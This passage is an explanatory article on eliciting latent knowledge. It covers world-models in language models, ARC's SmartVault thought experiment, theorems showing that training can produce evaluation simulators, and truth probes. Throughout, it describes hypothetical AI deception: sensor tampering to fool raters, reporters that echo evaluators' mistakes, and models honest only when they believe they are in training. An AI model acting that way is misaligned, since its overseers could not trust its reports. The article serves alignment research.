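# Eliciting latent knowledge and intervening on a model's world-model: absent AIs and counterfactual histories

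## What does it mean for a model to have a world-model and to know things it does not say?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it represents about the world, including facts the person asking cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in a 2021 report, using the example of a camera in a vault that may still show a diamond after a thief has taken it. The problem grows as AI systems come to know more than the people who use them. For instance, a system that reviews code might represent a program as unsafe but still say it is fine, because such answers received approval in training.

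People who can find where a model represents a fact might also change that representation and see what the model then predicts. They could ask for a forecast of a world in which no other powerful AI exists, or for a history in which one event went differently. Reading what a model represents and changing it both assume that the model contains something like a picture of the world, and that people can access it.

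### Predictors and their cameras

Most chatbots and AI agents run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In the main stage of training, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. At that stage the model is a predictor whose outputs are its best guess at what someone would observe next.

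A predictor has a world-model if it computes its predictions from internal states that represent parts of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that in robotics and video generation, the term also covers video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor as a kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Some variables stand for hidden aspects of the world, and others for what a camera records. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that collects its training text. People write about some of what happens, part of that writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split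 it into tokens. The model cannot observe anything that leaves no trace in this process.

A good predictor still has to model much that its camera does not show, because things outside the frame can affect what the camera shows later. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that represented only authors would predict text badly. Hubinger and colleagues expect a capable model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and remote parts of the world only coarsely. Even the date is a hidden variable, which the model has to estimate from the text.

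To predict what comes next, the model infers which states of the world probably produced its observations. If someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very likely there yesterday. These inferences depend on what the model already knows. If a model is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area and knows little else about him, it might guess that he moved home to his family, but if it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

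This is a hypothesis about what training produces, and Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives, including a loose collection of rules of thumb. The best evidence that networks infer hidden states comes from artificial sources of text, where researchers know the hidden state exactly. Suppose a source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and a reader joins partway through. After seeing a single 0, the reader should assign a probability of 2/3 to its being the fixed 0 and 1/3 to its being the random digit. If a second 0 follows, the first must have been the random digit and the second the fixed 0, so the digit after them must be 1.

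Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example to separate learning how the source works from inferring which state it is in now. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on more intricate sources of the same kind. A linear function of the networks' activations, the numbers they compute while processing an input, recovered the probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the hidden states. For one source, the networks also distinguished states that lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the ideal reader's beliefs accounted for almost all of the pattern in the activations (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while next-token predictions accounted for much less (0.31).

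Large models do something similar with sources that appear only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. Linear functions of the activations recovered the ideal reader's beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the represented belief with an unrelated one, the models' predictions became much worse, which suggests that the predictions depend on that representation. However, the researchers had picked sources that the models already predicted well.

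The result is weaker in text that looks natural. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary prose while a hidden switch with eight positions slightly altered its style of prediction, then trained a small model on the output. The best guess read from the small model's activations matched the switch's position 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. A control model trained on text in which the switch jumped at random did nearly as well. So the small model tracked the switch mostly by recognising the marks that each position leaves in the text, and only a little by having learned how the switch moves.

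*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world-model, and that its activations must encode that world-model because its choices are a function of them. The world-model may still be hard to find in the activations.

### A test for having a world-model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world-model by what goes on inside the network, because good predictions are not enough to show that a system has one. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and few people would say it had a model of the game.

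Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of the living room, w, into an image, α(w). The first part of the network turns the image into activations, f₁(α(w)), and the rest turns the activations into commands for the motors. A person could describe the situation more simply by the robot's position on a floor plan, φ(w). The network contains a world-model if some simple function g reads that position off the activations:

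g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least approximately.

The function g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the fact on its own and would reveal little about the network. Researchers usually require g to be linear. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from activations in this way.

Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world-model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same facts straight from the input. This is harder to meet than it seems, because counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map of geography and social relations. A world-model counts as emergent only if the facts cannot be read straight from the output either. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent whether a review is positive, but this representation is not emergent because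 the network outputs the same fact.

Finally, a world-model is causal if it affects what the network does. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when they held the neuron at one value, and unfavourable text when they held it at another. Later researchers ran similar tests on networks that play board games.

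These deliberately modest criteria require a network to represent the current state of the world, but not to work out the results of actions. A network may meet them in part, using a world-model alongside brittle shortcuts. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world-models, which hold for only some kinds of input.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a different test, based on how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. A model of planetary orbits that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate using forces. On some simpler tasks, the tested models tended to rely on a cruder summary of the world, the set of next tokens that the rules allow. The two tests can give different results, because a probe could find a correct world-state in a model that does not generalise from it.

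### Knowing, believing and saying

A latent variable is a fact about the world that the person asking cannot observe directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that whether a variable is latent depends on who is observing. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. An AI may have better sensors than a person, or it may be able to infer more from the same data. For example, a drone and its operator can both receive a laser scanner's readings, and the drone can work out the shape of every nearby object from them while the operator cannot interpret them at all.

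Honesty therefore differs from accuracy. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. A football referee who calls a player offside because a linesman mistakenly reported it is honest but wrong. The goal of ELK is honesty, which is possible even for a system that does not know everything.

Latent knowledge is what a model represents about the world but does not report, whether or not it is hiding anything. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures one form of it, hidden knowledge, which a model has about a question if some function of its internal states ranks the possible answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In the three language models tested, the internal ranking was consistently more accurate, by a relative average of 40%. The researchers could check the answers to these factual questions,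 but ELK is motivated by cases in which nobody can.

Here, a model "believes" something if it has an internal state that carries information about whether it is true, and its outputs depend on that state. A model "knows" something if it believes it and the belief is correct. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from stored beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. A sleeping person, for example, still has the stored belief that Paris is the capital of France.

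Not everyone accepts this vocabulary. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have also questioned whether a system that learns only from text can grasp what the text refers to. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply to Shanahan that a system's purpose does not determine how it achieves that purpose. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A network could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

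Whether a network has beliefs is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for answering it. A belief-like state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence does not change the verdict but negating it does. It should be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that if no internal state meets these standards, talking about a model's beliefs would not be very useful.

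Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied only the models' behaviour. They put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to each model about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening for kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief about each case, then used that to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. They were much less accurate for weak models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it is belief. The method is also limited for ELK, because a model whose answers all departed from its internal states in the same way would look just as consistent.

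The meaning of "knowledge" is no more settled. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asks whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami, and reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. *Beyond Questions* (2026) still found no agreed practical definition. Chalmers suggests that AI researchers can avoid much of this dispute. Even a thermostat has a state that represents the temperature, and a target temperature, whether or not it has a mind, and ELK needs only representations of this minimal kind.

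### Four ways to suppose that there is no other AI

Suppose that someone wants a model to predict a world without other powerful AIs. The request has at least four meanings, and they lead to different predictions. Take a predictor whose world-model has only three variables:

- C: advanced computer chips are plentiful. The predictor gives this a probability of 80%.
- A: another powerful AI exists. The probability is 50% if chips are plentiful and 5% if they are not.
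- N: a report appears which says that no such AI exists. The probability is 20% if the report would be true and 5% if it would be false.

Chips affect whether anyone builds another AI, which affects what reports appear. Before any supposition, the probability of another AI is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%. The supposition changes the predictor's probabilities as follows.

| Supposition | Another AI exists | Chips are plentiful |
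|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 80% |
| Observation conditional: a report says there is no other AI | 15% | 72% |
| World-state conditional: there is no other AI | 0% | 68% |
| Intervention: set "another AI exists" to false | 0% | 80% |
| Counterfactual: another AI does exist, but suppose it had not | 0% | 98% |

An observation conditional asks for a prediction given that someone observed something. A true report that no other AI exists has a probability of 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.118, and a false one has a probability of 0.41 × 0.05 = 0.0205. Another AI therefore exists in 0.0205 / 0.1385, or about 15%, of the cases in which the report appears. A second, independent report would lower this to about 4%, but no number of fallible reports would lower it to zero. Prompts work this way because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, people can condition a predictor only on what its camera could record. Even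 a newspaper's web address at the top of an article is another observation that somebody could have faked.

A world-state conditional is a prediction made given that something is true, whether or not anyone observed it. Conditioning on the other AI's absence makes that absence certain, but it also changes the predictor's beliefs about the cause. Plentiful chips make such an AI likely, so its absence is evidence that chips are scarce, and the probability that they are plentiful falls to 0.40 / 0.59, or 68%. In a richer world-model, the absence might equally be evidence of a war or a ban on AI research. Someone who wanted a prediction about the present world with only the other AIs removed would therefore get one about a somewhat different world.

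An intervention avoids this. It replaces the rule that gives one variable its value and leaves every other rule alone, a definition Friedl and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Setting A to false removes its dependence on chips, so the probability of plentiful chips stays at 80%. The intervention still changes A's effects, so the probability of the report becomes 20%. An intervention requires a model that represents which way causation runs. If the same probabilities had arisen because powerful AIs cause chips to be plentiful, setting A to false would lower the probability of plentiful chips to 68%.

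A counterfactual starts from what actually happened. Suppose another powerful AI does exist. Given that, the probability that chips are plentiful is 0.40 / 0.41, or 98%. The predictor keeps this probability, sets A to false, and recalculates only what depends on A, such as the report. An intervention alone describes what to expect in general if nobody has the AI, whereas the counterfactual describes this particular world, where chips are probably plentiful, without the AI. Real cases are harder because companies that build powerful AIs also order more chips, so a model would have to estimate how much of the actual supply would have existed without them.

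## Why is it hard to train a model to report what it knows?

Asking a model to suppose that no other powerful AI exists is useful only if its answers match what its world-model implies under that assumption. Developers could try to train for this by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, which can work for questions people can check. But a model can answer all of those questions correctly without having learned to report what it knows, and the difference would appear only in its answers to questions people can't check.

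### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. The vault holds a diamond and has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. A model called the predictor takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose video is predicted to get the highest rating.

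The search may find actions that keep a thief out, but it may also find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room. People would rate these just as highly, because they see only the video. Extra cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues think they are worth having, but do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the search can find ways around them.

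The predictor correctly predicts that the video will keep showing a diamond after the camera has stopped recording the room, which it could hardly do without representing the tampering in some form. Developers could therefore attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered "no" after every theft, people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

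To train the reporter, people need examples whose answers they are sure of. The simplest proposal is to put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that anyone watching can tell what happened, even when the AI clumsily tries to tamper. The reporter learns from these easy cases, and its developers hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor and its human evaluators both reason with Bayesian networks, the diagrams of causes and effects described earlier. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One reporter, the direct translator, finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and converts them into the person's terms. The other, the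 human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

As long as the evaluators make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so they score the same. Once a more capable system tampers with the camera in a way nobody would notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. And if the vault chooses its plans using the human simulator's answers, a plan can again succeed by fooling people.

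### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the examples. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can object that the situation makes no sense or that training would reject the bad reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another method.

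The breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, but the failure must be clear. The question should be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The model must understand the question, and its own predictions must depend on the fact it denies. With these requirements, the game doesn't need a definition of knowledge. If a system predicts a video correctly because it has worked out that a fake will replace the diamond, and then reports that the diamond is safe, few people would dispute that it knew its report was false.

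Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that methods that work on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning or time to find replacements. This approach also lets them test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. However, a counterexample doesn't show how often a method would fail in practice.

A proposal must also need only a little more computation than training the same system without a reporter, because otherwise a developer in a hurry would leave the reporter out.

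### Better-informed evaluators

The human simulator copies what an observer would conclude, so one remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then record what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits one of them. The observers think of three others, find no sign that anyone used those, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

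The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter also matches the operator's labels. But a superhuman system might corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that depends on undiscovered physics. Even a thorough observer who reasons only with existing human concepts would miss this, and so would the reporter.

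AI assistants could teach the evaluators the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and as helpful as their abilities allow. The evaluators would then learn through something like a very fast version of ordinary science. The predictor, however, learned through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, and this may take less computation for some kinds of knowledge. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, the evaluators would still not know everything the predictor knows when the computing budget ran out. A reporter that imitated the best-informed evaluator possible within that budget would fail on whatever that evaluator had not learned.

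### Penalties and consistency checks

A bad reporter can learn to imitate better labels too, so the builder can instead penalise features of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only rules for turning some of the predictor's variables into human concepts, so a penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator, at least when the predictor is small.

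The human simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the direct translator's complexity grows as the predictor's concepts become less like theirs. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or physical fields. At some point a model of human reasoning could be simpler than the translation. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

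Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computation more promising. It could favor the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, over the human simulator, which has to reason its way to a conclusion as a person would. But if the training examples require only easy human reasoning, the human simulator needs no more computation as predictors grow, while even looking up an answer in a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take a lot. They leave open whether harder training questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

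Another proposal is to penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation, but this can encourage wrong answers. The rationale is that a human simulator seems to need the finished video, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. However, a careful robber might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still uncertain. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" at that point, and would avoid the penalty even if the diamond is then stolen.

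Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, except that in one the fake screen in front of the camera later tears. A human simulator reports tampering only in the case with the torn screen, which would look suspicious to someone comparing the two answers. The breaker replies with a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent under the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists, because several consistent stories usually fit the same observations. It might need more computation than honest translation, in which case a penalty on computation would remove it. They call their argument on this point far from watertight.

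### When a model's concepts differ from ours

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Imitative generalisation, the most ambitious proposal for better labels, shows why this is the core difficulty. A procedure would search for the change to people's beliefs that would let them predict the videos best. People would then adopt the new beliefs and use them to label the examples, so that they no longer lagged behind the predictor.

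This works if the new beliefs add to the old ones, for instance by explaining transistors while leaving the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has neither concept. People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues describe several forms such a mismatch could take. An AI might represent atoms where people represent objects, or predict how a society will develop using principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a network works partly with structures that people would not recognise as concepts. To researchers who study today's language models, parts of those models already look like this, though better tools may show that these parts represent familiar concepts.

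The problem may be solvable despite a mismatch. Suppose aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, along with the software that turns it into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's laws ourselves, but now we could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to people and tables. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. However, nobody has described a procedure that would recognise it in every case, and a careless search could find another human simulator instead.

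Christiano and colleagues also make the problem easier by requiring answers only to questions with a clear meaning. An AI might represent a chair as a pattern in constantly changing fields, in which nothing persists from one minute to the next. It should still answer "yes" when asked whether this is the same chair that was here a minute ago, because being the same chair helps explain why it looks as it did. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to distinguish these two histories, even if it cannot explain the replacement in terms that people understand.

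### What correct feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues show that a serious problem remains even without concept mismatch. They assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. They define a training strategy as an objective that scores answers, a way of collecting examples, and an algorithm that turns an initial model into a trained one. The objective can depend only on what the developers observe.

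Their results begin with the difference between true answers and honest ones. An honest model may give a false answer because it lacks information, like the referee misled by a linesman, or because it misunderstands the world, like a referee who wrongly believes his linesmen were bribed and overrules a correct call in good faith. A capable enough model with enough information to settle the question has neither problem, so its honest answers and true answers are the same. Even for a less capable model, rewarding true answers encourages honesty, because the model earns the most reward by giving its best guess.

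Developers do not reward true answers directly, though. They reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's verdict and o what the model observes. The two kinds of model choose their answers as follows:

- an honest model gives the answer y with the highest value of P(Y = y | o);
- an evaluation simulator gives the answer y with the highest value of P(E = y | o).

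The evaluation simulator is the human simulator again, except that the evaluator could be a panel, a set of automatic tests or another AI.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pieces of code, and an honest model and an evaluation simulator both understand all of them perfectly. Their scores then depend on the engineer's mistakes.

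| The engineer's labels | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 50 pieces, at random | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong on all 50 pieces that contain a certain timing bug | 950 | 1,000 |

Random mistakes reduce both models' reward equally, since neither can predict them. The timing bug is a learnable mistake because, given what the model observes, the engineer's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every model that does as well as possible on the training objective is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest. This is because an honest model would receive less reward.

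An evaluator can make learnable mistakes even about bugs that it usually catches. Suppose a model thinks a piece of code has a 60% chance of containing a bug, and the engineer catches that bug 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The engineer then has only a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of marking the code as faulty, so the model is more likely to match the label by answering "correct", even though the honest answer is "faulty".

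Suppose all the engineer's training labels are correct, as in the table's top row. An adversary later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model labels the code faulty and the evaluation simulator labels it correct, although nothing in their training distinguished them. The impossibility theorem generalises this case to any evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not favour one model over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

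The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour achieves both goals there, so training may produce a model that tries to match the evaluator everywhere. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and the model gives the evaluator's wrong answer. The model has kept all its abilities, but it pursues a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one in training. AI researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

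Economists have long studied how to reward people for revealing what they privately believe. A proper scoring rule, for instance, rewards forecasters so that reporting their real probabilities earns them the most on average. Friedl and colleagues explain why this does not solve the problem. Scoring an answer requires knowing how things turned out, which developers cannot observe in the hard cases. Scoring rules also work by rewarding each answer, while a deployed model should answer honestly even when no reward follows.

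### What the theorem leaves open

"Indifferent" here means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could produce either of two models. The theorem applies to strategies that could produce any model that performs perfectly in training. It rules out a guarantee of honesty for these strategies but does not show that dishonesty is likely. Most of the conclusion follows from the assumption of indifference, because a strategy that may produce any perfect performer may also produce a bad one. The proof adds that a bad one exists even when every label is correct.

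In practice, gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others, and developers can add penalties like those in the 2021 report. If such a bias reliably favoured honest models, the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not cover feedback based on a model's internal states, which probes might provide, since two models that behave identically in training may still compute their answers differently. Friedl and colleagues leave this kind of feedback to future work.

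The theorem on learnable mistakes is limited in a different way, since it applies only to models that do as well as possible on the training objective. A model that scores slightly lower could still be honest. The theorem also assumes that an answer affects only the model's reward, but in the vault the answers help determine which plan the system carries out.

Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. In these results, the evaluator has a correct picture of the world and lacks only some of the observations, and the model and its developers share all their variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that if they don't share all their variables, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question concerns something that has no counterpart in the model's world-model.

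### Could honesty generalise anyway?

A reporter trained only on easy questions might also be honest on hard ones, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. The predictor has already had to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. An evaluation simulator would have to work out separately what someone else would conclude from the predicted observations.

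The penalties on the human simulator give this argument some support. Each makes the human simulator harder to learn in at least some cases, and the counterexamples depend on conditions that may be rare, such as a predictor whose concepts are extremely different from human ones. Christiano and colleagues first thought the main difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator. By the end of their report, they believed several of their techniques could do this in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

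These arguments are about which reporter would be simpler or use less computation, and the 2021 report contains no experiment that tests them. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still hoped others would study whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

Mistakes in the labels are the main reason to doubt that training will favor an honest reporter. If two reporters score equally well, a mild preference for the simpler one might decide which of them training produces. But if the evaluators make predictable mistakes, a reporter that reproduces those mistakes scores better than an honest one, and the preference for honesty has to outweigh that difference. Longer training also gives the model more opportunity to learn the mistakes. The hope of getting an honest reporter therefore looks most reasonable where developers can keep their training answers almost free of mistakes,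 even if that leaves them with fewer and easier questions.

Christiano has since become more worried about how trained models generalise. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty, and that the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely. A model that seeks reward and a model that simulates an evaluator both give the answer that will be judged correct, though the second could have no goal beyond answering questions. Christiano also thinks it is unclear whether larger-scale training would make models seek reward consistently, and he calls the present tools for controlling how they generalise very crude.

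### ARC's programme in 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, towards either solving ELK or explaining clearly why it is hard. ARC now works on the more general question of how to predict a network's behaviour from its structure instead of from tests. This matters for ELK because a reporter's honest answers in training do not show how it will answer elsewhere. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that an explanation of why a model's predictions are good in training could reveal when they will stop being good, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

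The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the method with the problem of estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe. Developers could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this takes far too long if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it directly. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million inputs and multiply them.

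ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a function on strings of n bits has an average output of 0, but it returns 1 on all hundred strings tested. An ordinary statistical estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for long strings, unless someone gave a reason why the function should return 1 on the rest. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that would make mechanistic estimates at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as large as the network and no easier for a person to read, because an algorithm would use it instead of a person.

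The results so far are for systems much simpler than language models. By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an algorithm for shallow networks with random weights that was competitive with sampling in tests. It also had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

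In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer, giving his own view, writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure that a trained network has and a random one lacks. ARC hopes to record this structure as training creates it, because it might be impossible to recover from the finished weights.

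Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of ARC's plan most relevant to the vault problem, would flag cases where an output looks good for the wrong reasons. The predictor normally predicts a video of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond is there. If it instead predicted that video because it predicted a change to the camera, the method would raise an alarm, and nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. Winer reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC has also spent little time recently on how to reward an AI for making the world better rather than for making its user think so, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

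Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He presents it as a backup in case existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down first, which he gives a 20 to 30% chance. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system.

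## Can what a model knows be read from its activations?

An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers, but the computations behind those answers should differ. Researchers might therefore read the predictor's beliefs from its activations, mainly using probes, instead of relying on its answers. Probes often recover facts that a model's answers misstate, but they also tend to pick up anything else that correlated with truth in their training data.

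### How to train and test a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects statements that people can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). The language model processes each statement in a series of steps called layers. The researcher records the activations at one layer, usually at the last word, because only by then has the model processed the whole statement. These activations form a list h of, typically, several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

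s = w·h + b

The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a probability that the statement is true, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can detect sabotage and unspoken deception, uses this loss at six depths of the network, with the labels reversed so that a high score signals a falsehood. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a simpler probe as a baseline. Its weights are the average activations for one class of statements minus the average for the other, so it needs no fitting.

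A fair test uses statements on subjects absent from the probe's training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on all but one of seven sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, animals and companies, and tested them on the one left out. The probes classified between 69% and 97% of the new statements correctly. When the scientific facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on them fell from just over 80% to around 40%, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned some feature that matches truth in plain sentences but often matches falsehood in negated ones.

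Part of the trouble was which layers researchers probed. Many results in this field are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on simple statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they scored about 0 on the same statements negated. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. A near-perfect score on familiar kinds of statements is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

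### Searching without labels

Labels come from people, but ELK is about questions that people cannot label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method meant to work without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

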